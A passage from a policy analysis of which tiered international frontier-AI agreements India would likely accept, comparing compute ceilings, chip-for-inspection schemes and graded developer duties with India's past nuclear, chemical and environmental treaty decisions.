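A rule based on two factors, the class a treaty puts India in and whether India would lose a weapon it wanted, fits all ten treaty decisions compared earlier. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if the decisions were independent, a rule that is right only 74% of the time would fit all ten one time in twenty.

The decisions are not independent, since four concern nuclear weapons, two concern chemical and biological weapons, and two concern the environment. If each group counts as one decision, adding the IAEA Board and the landmine treaty makes five. A rule that is right 55% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, would fit all five one time in twenty. These figures hold only if the rule was chosen before the decisions were known, and the two factors were chosen afterwards.

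The decisions about the export control groups and the 2008 waiver are not fully independent evidence, because they grew out of India's refusal to join the NPT and its 1974 nuclear test. The AI texts are more independent of one another, but India has not yet had to choose whether to accept a binding limit on its own AI developers.

Different governments also made these decisions. Indira Gandhi refused the NPT, a weak minority coalition blocked the test ban, Manmohan Singh negotiated the waiver, and Narendra Modi's government has handled AI. Successive governments' refusal to join the NPT may reflect a lasting national interest, but the refusal also became harder to reverse, because after 1998 India could have joined only by dismantling a declared arsenal. Modi's government inherited no such commitment on AI, so it has more freedom to depart from the nuclear pattern.

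## Which tiered AI obligations would India be likely to accept?

No government has yet offered India a binding agreement on frontier AI, but researchers have written proposals detailed enough to compare with what India has accepted and refused. They include a chip agreement modelled on the NPT, a draft treaty against superintelligence, and an Indian plan for a global ceiling on training. These proposals and the EU's existing law contain the elements of five designs.

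The table compares the designs on the same questions. Its last three rows are inferences from India's record, because the Indian government does not appear to have taken a position on any of these proposals. They assume conditions like those of late 2026, when India has no frontier developer. The confidence ratings are based on judgment rather than calculation, with high meaning about nine chances in ten and medium about two in three.

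| | Fixed list of states allowed frontier AI | One compute ceiling for all | Duties on developers above a threshold | Chips in exchange for inspections | Duties that rise with capability, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves an existing lead? | Yes | Partly, since finished models stay in use | No | Yes, for chip suppliers | Less than the others |
| Can India move up? | Only if the list reopens | No higher tier exists | Yes, by training larger models | Yes, by complying | Yes, with help |
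| Is consent respected? | Only in form | Depends on enforcement | Mostly | Only in form | Yes |
| Cost of refusal | Probably chips | From nothing to military attack | Some foreign markets | Advanced chips | The help |
| Who can veto entry? | Listed states | Nobody, except to a governing council | Nobody | Chip suppliers | Nobody, but donors control the help |
| Closest precedent | NPT | Test bans of 1963 and 1996 | Chemical Weapons Convention | 2008 nuclear deal | Montreal Protocol |
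| Predicted response | Refuse, unless India is listed | Accept a high ceiling, refuse a low one | Accept for now | Bargain, then accept limited inspections | Accept |
| Confidence | High | Medium for a high ceiling, high for a low one | Medium | Medium | High |

### A fixed list of states

Two of the proposals would put a few countries in charge, though none lists the countries that may train frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. India is not a treaty ally of the United States, so it could not count on being included.

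The other is the draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe. Their draft bans the largest training runs for every member, but the United States and China would govern it as the first members of an Executive Council, each with a veto. The Council could amend the treaty by agreement among its members. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the Council would be "not obligated to adopt" them.

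India would very probably refuse an AI agreement that gave a higher status to a list of states and left India off it, as it refused the NPT. It would object more strongly if the list included China. Refusing would hurt India more than it did in 1968, because the listed states would probably control the supply of advanced chips, but India accepted a 34-year embargo on nuclear trade rather than join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

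India would probably accept a list that included it, since it has accepted favoured status whenever other countries offered it, from its seat on the IAEA Board to the 2008 waiver. Scher and colleagues leave this possibility open, as they take no position on which countries should join the Council later and expect governments to bargain over membership. But the Council decides by consensus, so China could keep India out, as it has done in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

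### One ceiling on training compute

In Founding Fuel, Sundeep Waslekar, head of the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, proposes an "AI of Humanity Agreement" with a very high ceiling on computation. It would cap training at 10^28 operations for an initial ten years, and would also cap inference, the running of a finished model, at 10^21. Experts would have to validate the figures, and auditors would check compliance. Waslekar expects the agreement to restrict only a few very ambitious companies, mostly American and Chinese. He specifies no penalty for countries that stay out.

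India would probably accept such a cap, as it accepted the 1963 test ban when it had no nuclear weapons to test. Confidence in this judgment is only medium because the Indian government has not taken up the idea and the US government opposes limits of this kind. India would also want China to join.

Scher and colleagues set much lower limits, and add a second line below which training is free.

- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
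- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a government must report the run beforehand, including all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
- Above 10^24, training is forbidden unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology.
- Further training of models that existed before the treaty is forbidden above 10^23.

The approval rule treats countries unequally, although the 10^24 limit is the same for everyone. An Indian company would need a Chinese official's permission to train a medium-sized model, but no Indian official would have the same power over a Chinese company. Inspections of suspected sites would also need the Council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of its own sites. India made a similar complaint in 2025 about the Security Council's role in the Biological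 Weapons Convention.

The ceiling would also take effect after the leaders had trained their best models. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Their owners could keep using them, and the treaty would give other members no right of access. India could object to this as it objected in 1996 to the advantage held by countries with long records of nuclear testing. The drafters can fairly reply that the leaders would give up the most future progress. They list the loss of the American lead among their plan's drawbacks.

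India would object most strongly to the enforcement clauses. In 1996 it complained of "implied coercion" over the test ban, and this draft treaty would make the coercion explicit. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, on credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits. These actions include sabotage by cyberattack and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. A member could withdraw after 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, and Article XII would still apply to it.

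The drafters justify these terms by noting that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and they argue that the world could not survive even one such exception for superintelligence. India's record is therefore part of their case for a treaty that countries cannot safely refuse.

India would almost certainly refuse to sign this text as written. It is much less certain that India would keep refusing, because the United States and China have never jointly threatened it with force over a technology. A seat on the Council, or inspectors who worked for the treaty's technical body instead of for China, would remove some of India's objections.

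### How much room each ceiling leaves

Waslekar writes that his cap of 10^28 operations is 100,000 times what India's current language models use, which implies about 10^23 operations for an Indian model in mid-2025. The table compares this figure with the limits in the two proposals and with two legal thresholds.

India's public programme had 38,000 AI chips in late 2025, according to Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026). The last column shows how long those chips would take to reach each line if all of them were H100s, worked on a single model and ran at 40% of peak speed. In reality, they are spread among many users.

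| Line | Operations | Compared with an Indian model of 10^23 | Time on 38,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence draft, approval required | 10^22 | One-tenth | 11 minutes |
| Superintelligence draft, limit on retraining older models | 10^23 | Equal | 2 hours |
| Superintelligence draft, ban on new training | 10^24 | 10 times | 18 hours |
| EU AI Act, extra duties | 10^25 | 100 times | 8 days |
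| American diffusion rule, withdrawn in 2025 | 10^26 | 1,000 times | 11 weeks |
| AI of Humanity Agreement, cap | 10^28 | 100,000 times | 21 years |

India's models already use ten times the training compute at which the superintelligence draft would require American and Chinese inspectors to approve a run, and a tenth of the compute at which it would ban one outright. The training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). If the compute used to train Indian models grew at that rate, it would reach the ban in about 20 months and Waslekar's cap in a little over eight years, near the end of the cap's first term.

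The tenfold gap between 10^23 and 10^24 may be out of date, because a project that received 8% of the chip-hours the Indian government had allocated by July 2026 could have passed 10^24. India therefore has much more to lose from the superintelligence draft than that gap suggests. Under the Indian plan, it would lose almost nothing for years.

### Duties on any developer above a threshold

A threshold can also trigger duties instead of a ban. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Finnish and Norwegian call of September 2026 asks for similar duties worldwide.

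India would probably accept a treaty of this kind, because its obligations would fall first on American and Chinese companies. The rule would not sort countries into classes, and an Indian developer could cross the threshold whenever it was ready to meet the obligations. The Chemical Weapons Convention works the same way for chemical plants, and India has accepted hundreds of inspections under it. Even if India refused the treaty, Indian companies that sell large models in the EU would still have to follow EU rules.

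India's domestic policy also favours tiered obligations. Its AI guidelines of November 2025 call for liability graded by function, risk and whether the developer took due care. According to Waslekar and colleagues, the guidelines also recommend independent audits and risk assessments before deployment for high-risk uses. Their think tank wants the government to require a national security report on every model, Indian or imported.

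The burden on India would grow over time if the threshold stayed fixed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 training operations by the end of 2028. If Indian developers started with a model at 10^23 in mid-2025 and doubled the compute of their models every six months, they would reach 10^25 at about the same time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, concludes that regulators will have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

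India would probably argue for raising the threshold, much as it has argued over risk scores in chemical inspections. It would also want an Indian authority to carry out the tests, and would almost certainly insist on an exemption for military models. Confidence that India would accept the obligation is only medium, because its attitude could change once an Indian company was close to the threshold.

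### Chips in exchange for inspections

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement borrows from Article III of the NPT, which forbids members from exporting nuclear material to non-nuclear-weapon states without safeguards. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier training and check whether countries followed them. Members of the agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that passed.

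Belfield would introduce it in four phases.

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records who owns it.
2. Sellers keep a record of custody, which auditors check at random.
3. New chips carry security features, which could include location checks and remote enforcement.
4. Suppliers withhold chips from countries outside the system.

A country that failed to comply could return by coming into compliance, so India could move up through its own conduct, which it could not do under the NPT. Belfield still expects critics to call the agreement arrogant and to say that it divides states unfairly, as they say of the NPT. India would have good reason to agree, because the agreement would need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as active members. These five control the supply chain, and India would have no say unless they gave it one.

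Refusal would also hurt India more than the nuclear embargo did, because AI chips become outdated within a few years and a country has to keep buying them. Belfield notes that each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. India would therefore find it harder to wait for better terms.

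India would probably bargain for something like the 2008 nuclear deal. It would draw up a list of civil data centres, open them to inspectors and keep government and military clusters off the list. Belfield's version of inspections might suit such a deal, since inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and could check randomly chosen chips without examining the work on them. India would be much less likely to accept inspection of every cluster in the country, the equivalent of full-scope nuclear safeguards.

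Remote enforcement would probably be the hardest term for India to accept. After the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models, Indian officials are unlikely to want chips that a foreign government can switch off. They may not face the choice soon. Ansari finds that the hardware checks a treaty would need most are the least developed. A tamper-resistant meter on each chip, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough. Until then, inspectors would have to rely more on visits, company records and electricity use.

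India could find this design easier to accept than other strict ones if China is left out. Belfield thinks this is more likely, with the agency made up of American allies. India would then face no Chinese veto, and the agreement would keep the best chips from China, its main rival. But the record doesn't clearly show how much chip inspection India would tolerate, so confidence in an eventual deal is medium.

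### Rising duties and help for countries that are behind

The fifth design would give developers heavier duties as their models became more capable, and would help poorer countries build AI and meet the rules. No proposal sets out both parts fully. Waslekar's plan covers the help for poorer countries, which includes an international research laboratory for science, health and climate, organised like the ITER nuclear fusion project, and three regional training centres in India, Brazil and South Africa.

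India would very likely accept this combination, especially if it hosted one of the centres. It accepted the Montreal Protocol on similar terms, and refusing would mean giving up help with the capacity gaps it has complained about.

It is less clear how India would behave once its own duties began to rise. Its position in climate negotiations suggests that it might ask to keep developing-country status in an AI agreement even after an Indian company had built a very capable model. The agreement could avoid part of the dispute over status by tying duties to the model or developer, and tying only assistance to the country.

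The help could also make the rules work better. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access without a supervised alternative drives users to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored models. Gomes expects more users to stay where auditors can see them if they are offered subsidised access to monitored computing.

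Money is the main obstacle, as the lack of firm funding promises at the New Delhi summit showed. India would be most willing to sign the agreement that required the most aid from the leading countries, so its willingness may never be tested.

### Why compute may put developers in the wrong tier

Most of these designs measure training compute because governments can estimate it before a model exists, but it is an increasingly poor measure of what the model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. The American diffusion rule, had it survived, would have treated those models as too small to control, and they used less than a hundredth of the compute that Waslekar's cap allows.

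*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, since smaller and harder-to-find clusters might be enough to train dangerous models. Another user replied that Kaplan had written about most of the models, not all of them, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more compute. That caution is reasonable, but a threshold that misses some frontier models is still only partly effective.

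Better training methods explain much of the change. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the factor at about six. At these rates, a developer whose methods were two years out of date would need 9 to 36 times as much compute as a leader to build an equally capable model. It could narrow the gap by copying published methods, but the leading companies keep many of theirs secret.

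A compute threshold could put an inefficient Indian company in the same tier as Anthropic, or a higher one, even if its model was much weaker. An equal compute ceiling would also let leading developers build better models than India could with the same number of operations. India could object to this as it objected to the test ban for allowing laboratory work.

Over a longer period, a fixed ceiling favours countries that are behind, because the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. If it falls threefold a year, the capability that takes 10^28 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^23 in ten years, not much more than Waslekar's figure for an Indian model in 2025. His cap would then let India catch up, but it would do little to stop anyone from building dangerous systems.

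Scher and colleagues try to close this gap by restricting research into better methods. Monitored runs could use only techniques on an approved list, and the United States and China could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The head of the technical body could also change the compute limits immediately for 30 days, after which the Council would have to approve the change. India would be agreeing to a limit that other governments could tighten without its vote, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its enrichment rule in 2011.

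There are less drastic remedies. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that an expert panel regularly revise the limit, using tests that show when a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter to decide which models to test more closely. Ho and colleagues offer a single scale for comparing the results of models that took different tests.

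Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before developers train it further for particular tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that each company use it to set limits on itself. Kaplan sees value in sharing the figures but lists three drawbacks to basing a limit on them. The measure would be weak in a treaty partly because it leaves out later training, which adds many of a model's skills.

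Any of these measures would lead to arguments over who designs the tests and who sees the results. India would probably want both decisions made by consensus. It could judge those decisions better if it could run the tests itself. But according to Waslekar and colleagues, its AI Safety Institute, founded in 2025, has no legal powers and works through partner universities and companies.

### Does India's consent matter?

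One could object that India's acceptance matters little while it has no frontier developer. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%, according to figures Gomes cites. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by those two countries could bring in the other developers or suppress their work. Belfield's agreement needs only the five chip-producing countries. The NPT worked for most of its members even though India stayed outside it, and India would be even less able to stop an AI agreement in its first years.

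Indian advocates reply that the country has other forms of influence. In a foreword to the report by Waslekar and colleagues, the former diplomat Pankaj Saran writes that India can demand responsible behaviour from AI leaders because it provides "large segments of customers, talent and data". India does have many customers, but they give it more influence over companies than over governments, as the June shutdown showed.

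A ban on AI research would need India's help to reach researchers there, while a rule on chips would not. A researcher barred from a project in California could continue it in Bengaluru unless India enforced the ban too. Waslekar and colleagues cite estimates of over a million people in India's AI workforce, but most of them apply existing models, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance the frontier.

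Data centres give India a stronger claim. Belfield warns of "compute havens", countries that attract developers by staying outside the rules. India could become one, because it plans large enough data centres, including a one-gigawatt site in Gujarat. Suppliers could refuse it new chips, but they could not easily disable those already installed. India's 38,000 public chips could in principle complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 11 weeks, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer operations than that. India still lacks the methods and experience to match those models, but a foreign developer could bring both.

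The claim that other states would follow India's example is probably the weakest of these. Waslekar hopes India could lead a core group with Brazil, South Africa, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The nuclear record gives little support for this, since India's seven partners of 1965 all joined the NPT without India. India might have more followers on AI, where many countries share its worry about access, but many of them also depend on American or Chinese technology.

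The objection is therefore mostly right when an agreement begins, but it weakens over time. As training becomes cheaper, more countries will be able to host a dangerous project, and an agreement will need more of them to cooperate. By then India may also have a frontier AI developer to protect, so governments that want India to consent to limits on AI would do better to ask early.
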